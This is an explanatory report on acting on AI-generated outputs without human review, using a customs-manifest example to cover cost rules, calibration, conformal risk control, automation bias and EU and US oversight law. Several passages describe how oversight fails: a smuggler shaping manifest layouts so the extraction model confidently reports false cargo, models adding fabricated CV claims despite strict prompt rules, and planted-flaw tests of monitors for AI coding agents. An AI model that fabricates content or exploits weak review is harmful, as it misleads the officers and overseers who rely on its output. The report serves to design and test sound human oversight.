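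*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

If delay costs $20 per inspection, reviewers reject 2% of true entries, and each missed prohibited cargo costs $5,000, the right-hand side is $205. Review is still worthwhile, but the action threshold rises from 6.25% to about 13%. If a missed cargo costs $10,000, the right-hand side is $290, and the authority would do better to send the crews without review.

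When officers can't review every output that qualifies, they should start with those with the highest *p* × *r* × *L* / *c*. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared a similar ranking with one based on risk alone. They used 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and assumed people could review 20%. Each ranking selected about 40% of the wrong answers for review. But after reviewers had made every correction the evidence allowed, 88% of all the wrong answers remained under the risk-only ranking, compared with 72% under the alternative.

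The new ranking improved results by sending reviewers errors that are easy to fix, such as a wrong number next to a table that gives the right one. In one run, it sent them no overstated conclusions about scope, and on average it left more of the severe errors uncorrected. An authority that can withhold a doubtful output without correcting it has less reason to favour errors that are easy to fix.

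### Losses that have no agreed price

The rule requires *L* and *c* to be measured in the same unit. That is reasonable for a port inspection, where the loss is mostly crew time and delay to the ship.

Governments put a money value on small changes in the risk of death, for example when deciding whether a road needs a crash barrier. Road users bear the risk but also benefit from the money saved. A family killed because of an invented entry in a target file gains nothing from the analysts' time that the military saved. Loss of liberty raises a similar problem. A wrongly arrested man bears *L* and the police bear *c*, so a rule that only compares the two lets the police save money by putting him at risk. Some laws require human review regardless of the result of this calculation.

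For escalation between states, nobody can estimate *L*. If wrongly boarding a ship has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that costs $10 trillion, the risk of war adds $10 billion to *L*, but at 1 in 100,000 it adds only $100 million. Records of past boardings could not be used to tell which chance is closer to the truth. Both figures justify a review, but the rule is a poor guide to how much review is enough. Even with an *L* of $100 million, an eighth reviewer would be worth $100 if each reviewer caught 80% of the fabrications that earlier ones had missed. Real reviewers who read the same report tend to miss the same errors, so a new source of evidence would probably help more than an eighth reviewer.

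An organisation can limit how often errors occur instead of putting a price on them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes that the owner of a process set a maximum rate for each critical error, such as recording a payment with the wrong sign. The system may act alone only if the upper confidence bound for every one of these error rates is below its limit. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free cases. The owner may not relax a limit after seeing the test errors.

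Choosing the limits is as much a moral judgement as choosing a price. But the public can more easily understand and dispute a limit of "no more than one wrongful arrest in 10,000" than a dollar figure in a formula.

### When genuine cases are rare

The *p* in the rule is the probability that the output about to trigger an action is false, which can be far higher than the pipeline's general fabrication rate. In 1 manifest in 1,000, the extraction step invents a detail that would raise a flag, but 10 of the 19 entries on the list are false before any check. The correct *p* for a port inspection is therefore 0.53, and reviewing an entry prevents an average loss of about $840. Using *p* = 0.001 would put the benefit of review at $1.60.

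The difference comes from the rarity of prohibited cargo. If a share π of manifests describes prohibited cargo, the pipeline flags a share *s* of these, and fabrications put a share *u* of the others on the list, then

false share of the list = *u*(1 − π) / [*u*(1 − π) + *s*π]

The next table keeps *s* at 90% and *u* at 0.1%, as in the invented example, and changes only how common prohibited cargo is.

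| Manifests with prohibited cargo | Genuine entries per 10,000 manifests | False entries per 10,000 manifests | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 10 | 99% |

The pipeline is equally accurate in every row. To bring the share of false flags in the third row down to 10%, the developers would have to cut flag-raising fabrications from 1 in 1,000 manifests to 1 in 100,000.

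Components for a nuclear weapons programme are presumably rarer on merchant ships than prohibited cargo is in this example. If chatbots even occasionally report such components falsely, a commander should expect an AI-generated report of them to be false until independent evidence supports it.

### Acting only when confident

The risk also varies from entry to entry, since a model is more likely to misread a smudged manifest than a clear one. In selective prediction, a system acts only when it is confident and refers other cases to a person. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective risk as the average loss on those cases. If every error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among the automatic actions.

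The idea of referring uncertain cases for review goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule for yes-or-no decisions. If referring a case is a fifth as bad as making an error, the system should decide alone only when one answer has a probability above 80%.

Two systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the audits right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% accuracy for clinicians and AI together, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet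 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors.

The researchers, most of whom work for Scale AI, chose each referral policy on one set of cases and tested it unchanged on another. The separate test matters because a threshold usually performs best on the cases used to choose it. The 76% target would be far too low for an arrest or a boarding.

Chow's rule works badly if the probabilities are wrong, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes, citing earlier research. A model's stated confidence therefore needs calibration before anyone uses it in such a rule. If confidence is calibrated, outputs with a stated confidence of 90%, for example, are right 90% of the time.

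In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. If the manifest pipeline were equally overconfident, an officer who trusted the 98% would use *p* = 0.02 and conclude that reviewing a port inspection prevents an average loss of only $32. With the true *p* of 0.18, review prevents an average loss of $288, which justifies its $100 cost.

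The authority can calibrate a model by having people check a few hundred outputs and grouping them by stated confidence. If 36 of the 200 outputs in the top group are fabricated, it assigns a *p* of 0.18 to future outputs in that group. The checked outputs need the same mix of cases as the daily stream. If half the entries in the test set are genuine but only 1 in 100 in the stream is, evidence that gives an entry a 50% chance of being genuine in the test set would give it only about a 1% chance in the stream.

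Calibration corrects a model's confidence estimates but cannot separate good outputs from bad ones within a confidence group. If a model puts nearly everything in the top group, the authority can only review nearly everything or nearly nothing. A model that overstates its confidence but still ranks its answers sensibly is more useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in mathematics and estimate its chance of solving each. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve.

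Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that recent commercial models' judgements were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of older models. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), was by far the worst calibrated of all models tested.

Other signals can identify errors better than a model's stated confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used a probe, a small program that estimates from a model's internal activity whether its answer is wrong. When people could review 20% of the answers to financial questions, the probe caught 12 percentage points more of Gemma-2-9B's errors than asking the model whether its answer was true. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did no better than a combination of signals from the model's output.

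A model can also check its own answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking cut Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% on one set of questions. On another set, the rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simpler score did better. An authority would have to compare such signals on its own documents.

Ordinary software should then apply the cost rule, because telling a model the costs can change its estimate of the risk. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI systems how likely each of 400 software changes was to fail a test. They asked once with equal costs for accepting a bad change and rejecting a good one, and once with a tenfold cost for accepting a bad change, along with the matching threshold. The evidence was identical, but the estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points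 on average, and not always in the same direction. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, which could explain the whole change for one system.

When the prompt included the high costs, all four systems did worse than if they had rejected every change. Losses fell when code applied the high-cost rule to the estimates made under equal costs, but mainly because the rule accepted almost nothing. When costs are high, a system without very good evidence may have no outputs that are safe to act on.

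### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, set it out, and the customs authority could use it as follows:

1. Collect hold-out data, meaning *n* past list entries that played no part in building the system. Officers check each one against its manifest.
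2. Define a loss with a known maximum, *B*. Here it is 1 if the system would act alone on a fabricated entry and 0 otherwise, so *B* = 1.
3. Choose a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. Here λ is the confidence an entry needs before the system acts alone. Raising it can turn an automatic action into a referral but never the reverse, so it never increases the loss.
4. Choose α, the highest acceptable average loss, such as 2%.
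5. Pick the lowest λ that satisfies the following condition, where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses on the hold-out entries at that setting:

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Adding *B* accounts for the worst possible outcome on the next entry. With 999 hold-out entries and a 2% limit, the system may act alone on at most 19 fabricated entries in the hold-out data, because (19 + 1)/1,000 = 2%. At about ten entries a day, collecting the 999 would take more than three months. A limit of one in a million would require at least 999,999 entries, even if none were fabricated. With fewer entries, the method selects the most cautious setting and refers every entry for review.

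The expected loss on the next entry is guaranteed to be at most α, provided that entry is exchangeable with the hold-out ones, meaning it could equally well have appeared anywhere among them. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poorly calibrated, because a poor score only makes the system refer more cases. In a test on images of growths in the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that the software missed. The average share missed over 1,000 random divisions of the data was 9.87%.

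The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected risk is an average over both the choice of hold-out data and the new case. An authority that happens to draw unusually easy hold-out entries could therefore choose a threshold with a true risk above 2%. An average of 2% can also hide a much higher risk for one group, such as handwritten manifests.

The limit in this example is also a share of all entries, including those that the system refers to an officer. If the system acts alone on only a tenth of entries, a limit of 2% of all entries could allow a fifth of its actions to be false. The authority might prefer to limit the false share of actions, but this share can rise or fall as the system becomes more cautious. For losses of this kind, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the basic method can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal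 Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some such losses, provided that the method for choosing the threshold is stable, which roughly means that one extra case changes the result very little.

### How the guarantee fails

If new cases differ from the hold-out data, the guarantee no longer applies. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a correction for changes in the mix of inputs. If handwritten manifests rise from 5% to 20% of the stream, the authority can count each handwritten hold-out entry four times as heavily. This works only if handwritten manifests are as hard to read as before, and it can't correct for a kind of form that the hold-out data don't contain.

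Salem and colleagues tested a related method that is meant to keep the error rate below a limit with a chosen probability. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for different subjects and levels of difficulty eliminated the observed violations for two models on one benchmark, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of these models answered no questions.

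Even changing a technical setting can break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested conformal prediction, an older, related method that returns a set of possible answers. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The researchers kept the questions and the eight small models the same but changed the models' temperature, which controls how strongly they favour their most likely answers, or the numerical precision of their calculations.

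On one hard benchmark, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. With different settings, that rate averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the worst case. In some other tests, changing the settings did little harm or even made the sets too conservative, so the effect is hard to predict. An operator who lowers numerical precision to save memory would need to repeat the calibration.

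*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that removes doubtful claims from a model's answer. When the method was calibrated on claims written by a different model, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially on mathematics. The share also fell sharply when some true claims were replaced with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target but left many more answers empty. Strict targets also left many answers empty. An empty answer counted as a success because it contained no false claims, so an authority should ask how often the system gives a useful answer.

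An adversary can do more damage because he chooses the inputs. A smuggler who wants the crews elsewhere could send harmless manifests laid out so that the extraction model wrongly reports a solvent with high confidence. If he keeps using a layout that works, almost every automatic action on his manifests could be false, even though the average rate in the hold-out data was 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a worst-case version of their method, but it covers only the kinds of manipulation that its users specify in advance, so entries that outsiders can influence also need other protection.

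### Limiting and reversing the damage

An organisation will act on some false outputs whatever threshold it chooses, but it can limit the harm by making actions slower, smaller or easier to reverse. This lowers *L*, which raises the action threshold. For example, if the authority could cut the loss from a false port inspection from $2,000 to $500, review would prevent an average loss of $60 and would no longer be worth its $100 cost.

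The simplest measure is a delay. If a ship stays in port for two days, the software can wait a few hours before it sends a crew, and cancel the search if a port record arrives that contradicts the cargo entry. The delay helps only if new information can arrive in that time and the software will act on it. In the financial scheme above, a failed check keeps the payment software switched off until someone has resolved the problem, so the payment can't go through just because a message was missed.

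The extraction step could also mark new cargo entries as provisional and exclude them from later searches until a text search or an officer has confirmed them. The 90 daily fabrications that raise no flag could then no longer make a future shipment look suspicious. Every program that reads the records would have to handle the mark correctly, because a single export that omits it would turn provisional entries into ordinary ones.

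A limit on the number of automatic actions reduces the damage from a sudden fault. The list normally has about 10 entries a day, so the authority might cap automatic inspections at 20 a day. If a software update made the extraction step add nonexistent solvents to 100 manifests, crews would search at most 20 ships before someone had to approve more. An hourly limit would stop the searches sooner. Neither limit would have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, where a single action could have done the damage.

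A stop rule switches off automatic action when the results look wrong. The authority expects about 1.5 false entries a day on the checked list, and crews can report when they find no trace of the cargo. If the authority stopped the pipeline after five or more confirmed false entries in one day, chance alone would trigger the rule about once every 54 days. If false entries tripled to 4.5 a day, the rule would trigger within three days about 85% of the time. For actions that produce no reports, such as log entries, the authority would have to rely on random audits. The rule should also specify who may restart the pipeline and what they must check first, because otherwise the easiest response is to restart it without checking.

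After someone finds a false claim, the organisation needs to recall every record derived from it. Suppose a cargo entry lists solvent, but a crew opens the container and finds only furniture. Correcting that entry alone would leave the solvent in the summary, the importer's history and perhaps a warning to another port. To find these, the software must store with each record the identifiers of its source records. It can then trace the links forward from the false entry and mark every record that depends on it.

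Deleting all those records would also remove true information. A better approach is to regenerate each one without the false claim and compare the results. A ship that is still high-risk without the solvent can stay on the list, while one that drops to low risk should come off. People who have already received the claim need a correction that names the false statement, because they may not notice the change in a new version of a long report. The links can't trace a sentence once someone copies it into an email or reads it out at a meeting, so the authority also needs a record of who received each report.

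The authority can test its recall procedure by planting a false entry in a copy of the system, letting it spread for a week and then recalling it. How many derived records the procedure misses, and how long it takes to find the rest, show how well the authority could undo a real error. If the procedure can't find most of the derived records, the authority should estimate *L* assuming that the false claim will stay in use.

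## Making human review an effective check

The cost rule for review assumed a reviewer who catches 80% of fabrications. If she caught only 20%, reviewing an entry with a 15% risk of being false would still cost $100 but would prevent an average loss of $60 instead of $240. Many organisations depend on human review without knowing whether their reviewers' catch rate is closer to 80% or 20%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate their output. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible use in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it cites is a very small study in which experts accepted deliberately false reports on cyber threats as often as real ones.

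### An experiment with a hiring pipeline

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) measured what a reviewer adds to a pipeline that rewrites CVs. One step adapts a CV to a job advertisement, and later steps use the new CV to write interview questions and comment on the candidate's answers. If the first step invents a certificate, an interviewer may end up asking about it.

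The test used ten artificial CVs, each paired with two job advertisements. For every CV, Takano listed the true claims and some plausible false ones, such as a certificate the candidate did not have. Each advertisement also asked for something missing from the CV, to test whether the model would falsely add it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed each of the 20 pairs three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 180 runs. The first condition was fully automatic and used an ordinary prompt. The second added strict rules to the prompt against unsupported additions and exaggerated qualifications. The third used the ordinary prompt, but the pipeline stopped after generating the CV and again after generating the interview questions so that a person could correct the text.

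Takano was the only reviewer and checked in a fixed order, with the lists of true and false claims at hand. Each session lasted at most about two and a half hours.

Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked the rewritten CVs for fabrications. Takano chose a judge from another vendor because models tend to favour output from their own family. To test the judge, Takano assessed 20 CVs without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 17. After rechecking the other three, Takano concluded that the judge had been right about 18 of the 20. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be from about 70% to 97%.

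| Result | Automatic | Strict rules | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs with at least one fabrication | 96.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Fabrications per CV | 6.80 | 0.92 | 2.82 |
| True claims kept | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% |

The strict rules left fabrications in half of the CVs. Most were new, unsupported claims, which the rules had explicitly prohibited. The CVs in the third condition averaged 6.88 fabrications each before review, and the reviewer removed 59% of them. Of the 58 CVs that contained a fabrication before review, 14 contained none afterward. One CV that had contained none before review contained a fabrication afterward.

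| Kind of fabrication | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Item from the list of false claims | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Inflated or altered claim | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Missing qualifier, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claim without support | 244 | 111 | 55% |

An invented name was easy to notice because the original CVs deliberately had no names, but a reviewer has to compare the two versions closely to notice that the word "basic" is missing.

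The results give little support for Takano's argument that human review provided near-certain protection against the worst errors while no prompt did. No CV had an invented identity, either under the strict rules or after human review. The bait appeared as a qualification in three of 57 CVs written under the rules and in one of 57 after human review, too small a difference to mean much. The difference between 50% and 75% of CVs with a fabrication could also be due to chance.

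Combining the rules with review might work better than either alone, but the experiment did not test this. If the reviewer caught 55% of what the rules missed, about 0.4 fabrications per CV would remain. The reviewer would have fewer corrections to make but would still have to read every CV in full to find the remaining errors, so the workload would probably fall by less than the 86% that Takano expects based on the drop in fabrications.

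The paper doesn't report review time per CV, so we don't know how long it would take to remove about four fabrications from each. The reviewer followed a written protocol but still confirmed one CV without editing it. Takano thinks human review may work better than these results suggest, because the reviewer had no software to highlight changes. But an ordinary recruiter would not have a list of likely false claims, and would know the CVs less well than the person who designed the test. In a smaller test of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, 18 of 20 CVs contained a fabrication when the prompt had no strict rules.

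### How a model's answer affects the reviewer

A reviewer who has read both the evidence and the model's answer may still confuse which information came from which. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered experiments, with 295 and 242 participants. People read standard information about medications, received an AI reply containing fabrications of varying severity, and chose a medication. In the first experiment, more severe fabrications changed how people understood a risk and how they weighed the medications' onset and duration. People were also more likely to confuse the sources of what they had read, especially when the AI had invented a causal explanation.

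In the second experiment, people explained their choices aloud. Those who had received stronger fabrications used more of the false content in their reasoning, relied less on the original information and evaluated the claims less critically. The stronger fabrications had a more limited effect on what people later passed on. A summary that explains why a furniture importer might need solvent could therefore mislead a customs officer more than the solvent entry alone. She might later remember reading the explanation in the manifest.

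Reviewers may also follow a model's preferences even when its output contains no factual errors. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two white and two non-white candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When simulated recommendations strongly favoured one group, people favoured that group up to 90% of the time. Even some people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices substantially.

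Because the four candidates were equally qualified, following the recommendation did not make any single choice worse. The bias was visible only across many choices. An officer who approves inspections one at a time could similarly miss that the pipeline selects too many ships from one country, so someone also needs to check the totals for each country.

### Experiments in national security settings

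In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

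People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Reliance on AI was highest among people with a moderate background in it, who switched after AI advice an estimated 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so these rates don't measure error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft for themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, while the comparison group did so 18.2% of the time. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were volunteers and the two surveys were three years apart.

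The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and kept it.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the algorithm or analyst as extensively tested, although the advice was just as random. An authority that tells its officers a pipeline is well tested should therefore expect them to question it less.

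People are especially likely to defer to a machine when they cannot recheck the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulations of drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, labelled as showing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its label, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, gave an opinion chosen at random.

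When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was not a model of how the military identifies targets, and they did not recruit people for military expertise. But an officer who has only a summary is in a similar position, since she can't return to the original evidence either.

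### Why careful reviewers miss fabrications

Checking all 10,000 manifests at two minutes each would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 officers working full eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, the time per target reported from Gaza (an account that Kahn and colleagues consider probably incorrect), it would still take 56 hours a day, and officers would barely have time to open each manifest. Checking only the 15 ships on the inspection list would take half an hour at two minutes each.

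More time would not help an officer who cannot open the manifests. Even an officer who can open them would come across a fabrication only about once every three hours and 20 minutes if she checked the full stream. Most of her checks would confirm that the pipeline was right, so she would be tempted to skim. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A better model could therefore make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. An officer who checks the inspection list against the manifests would soon learn to be suspicious, because 6 of the 15 entries are false.

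*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal filing that cited nonexistent cases in the usual form. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside. Lawyers and judges know how to look up a case, so expertise and access to sources are not enough unless reviewers use them.

An officer may also have good reasons to approve an entry she doubts. The software may let her approve with one click but require a written explanation for a rejection, and her manager may count how many entries she completes. If she removes a ship that turns out to carry solvent, people will blame her, but they may blame the software for a pointless search. Her review also achieves little if crews leave at eight o'clock whether or not she has finished. She has the authority to stop an inspection only if the software holds each ship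 back until she approves it and her manager accepts the delay.

### Cargo missing from the list

Even a careful review of the list leaves one prohibited cargo a day undetected and 94 fabrications in the records. Omissions can be more common than fabrications. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study in which 3.45% of clinical summaries left something out and 1.47% contained a hallucination.

A random sample of 300 unlisted manifests would take ten hours to check and have only a 3% chance of including the missed cargo. Ordinary software could narrow the search by looking for the names of controlled goods in the manifests themselves. If it flagged 150 unlisted manifests a day, officers could read them in five hours. They would find a solvent that the extraction step had skipped, but not one that the shipper had described as furniture.

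### Designs that improve review

An officer could read the manifest and record her own decision before the software shows her the summary. Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing a similar measure, a period of deliberation before people see AI advice. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced their overreliance on AI.

Deciding first is not enough, however, because the participants in the aircraft and drone experiments all answered before they received advice, and many still abandoned their answers. The manifest should therefore stay open beside the summary, and an officer who changes her decision should have to point to the evidence that changed her mind.

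The software could also require the officer to select the line in the manifest that names the cargo before she can approve an inspection. If the model invented the solvent, there will be no such line. The evidence for this rule is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to verify output independently. The hiring experiment also suggests that reviewers need help comparing each claim with its source, especially in noticing missing qualifiers. The officer should find the line herself, because if the software highlights one, she may approve it without noticing that it reads "solvent: none".

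A second officer can review the same entries without seeing the first one's decisions. Keeping them separate matters because people defer to other people as well as to machines. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst described as extensively tested. Blind double review also provides an estimate of how many errors both officers missed. If they find *a* and *b* fabrications and *c* of these are the same, then

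estimated total = *a* × *b* / *c*

In a month, the list has 450 entries, of which about 180 are false. Suppose the first officer finds 144 false entries and the second finds 135, including 108 that the first also found. Together they have found 171. The estimated total is 180, so they have missed about nine. The first officer caught 108 of the second's 135, so her estimated catch rate is 80%. The formula assumes that the officers' errors are independent. If both tend to miss the same difficult entries, it will underestimate the total. The second review takes 15 hours a month.

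The authority can measure the catch rate more directly by planting known fabrications among the real entries. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies whose AI agents write code. The test measures the share of planted flaws that neither the automatic monitors nor the human reviewers find. As a precedent, the paper cites US tests that place samples with known but undisclosed results among real patient samples.

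The planted errors need to resemble the ones that matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific manuscripts that contained changed numbers, exaggerated claims and reversed conclusions. Equivalent changes to the manifests would be from 20 drums to 200, from "may contain solvent" to "contains solvent", and from "no solvent" to "solvent". In an experiment on AI-written code, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes between defects that the visible automatic tests expose and defects that pass them. If an automatic check screens the list first, the authority should plant fabrications that get past it, since those are the ones officers will receive.

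The authority should also count how many genuine entries the officer rejects. Comparing her results at the start and end of a shift would show whether she needs shorter sessions. Planted errors might also help her stay alert when real ones are rare.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording, in everyday use, whether and how a person reviewed an output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects people found and when, and how serious the defects were. Defects found after approval are especially informative. If, in one month, crews report 40 false entries that an officer had approved, she missed at least those 40, whatever her score on the planted ones.

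### When an automatic check does better

Requiring a person's approval does not make every decision safer, because people also make serious errors when an automated system is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

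For a narrow task such as comparing a cargo entry with a manifest, an automatic check with a measured error rate may be better than human review. The check on the inspection list catches 75% of false entries, leaving 1.5 of the 6. An officer who catches only half by the end of a long shift would leave 3. In the hiring experiment, adding a few instructions to the prompt left about a third as many fabrications as a person following a detailed protocol did.

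But a measured catch rate applies only to the kinds of error in the test. An officer can also notice an unfamiliar problem and phone the port or ask for a container to be opened, which might expose a shipper's lie. She needs time for this, and routine comparisons may take up most of it.

The authority can test the officer and the automatic check on the same planted fabrications and compare what each misses. If she catches half of those that the check misses, her review of its output would reduce false entries from 1.5 to about 0.75 a day. If she catches almost none of them, her half hour would be better used on manifests that never reached the list.

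## Rules and disagreements about acting without a human check

Some laws require human oversight, so an organisation may have to keep its reviewers even if its automatic check outperforms them. Most of these laws require that a person either approve the action or be able to intervene, but few require anyone to compare the output with its source, which is how an officer would find an invented cargo.

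### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, border control and hiring. Article 14, as currently published by the European Commission, requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

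This rules out one form of nominal review, in which the reviewer has no power to reject anything. But Article 14 sets no minimum review time and does not mention access to sources, so it would not help the customs officer who sees only the summaries.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows one of them to be the person operating the system. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are among the most likely users, but they need not follow the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

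Two people can also confirm the same fabrication, such as a jaw that a generative model added to a blurred face. The rule would work better if it required them to use the original image.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even in civilian use, the manifest pipeline would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses mostly concerns decisions about people, not cargo. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

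### What American rules require

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons be tested realistically and allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. It applies only to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that writes intelligence reports.

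The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems. Verification here means establishing that a system meets its requirements, and a system that passes can still report a cargo that does not exist. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable, but that passage concerns civil liberties and unlawful surveillance, not the accuracy of the information they act on.

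The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for faster and wider use of AI. That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Such a clause specifies what the department may do with a model, but it doesn't require a person's approval or a check of the content.

The main text for civilian agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An appeal can expose a fabrication only if the person affected learns what the system recorded about them.

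The Pentagon has a stricter rule for software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since 8 September 2026 Pentagon developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified input and review it for logical errors and security flaws before using it. They must also record which models they used. Code is easier to check than most intelligence because developers can run it. But a cargo manifest is not hard to read, and a similar rule for intelligence would have required the analyst in the Chinese ship case to compare the chatbot's finding with the manifest.

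| Rule | Role of a person | Must anyone check the content? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems in general | Can interpret, override and stop the system | No |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people confirm each match | Yes, with exceptions |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate" judgment over the use of force | No, but the system needs testing |
| "Any lawful use" contract clause | None specified | No |
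| White House memorandum, June 2026 | Commanders accountable for lawful use | No, but the system needs testing |
| M-25-21, high-impact civilian AI | Trained people oversee the system | No, but the system needs testing |
| Pentagon software rule, September 2026 | Developers accountable for the code | Yes |

### The argument that speed is decisive

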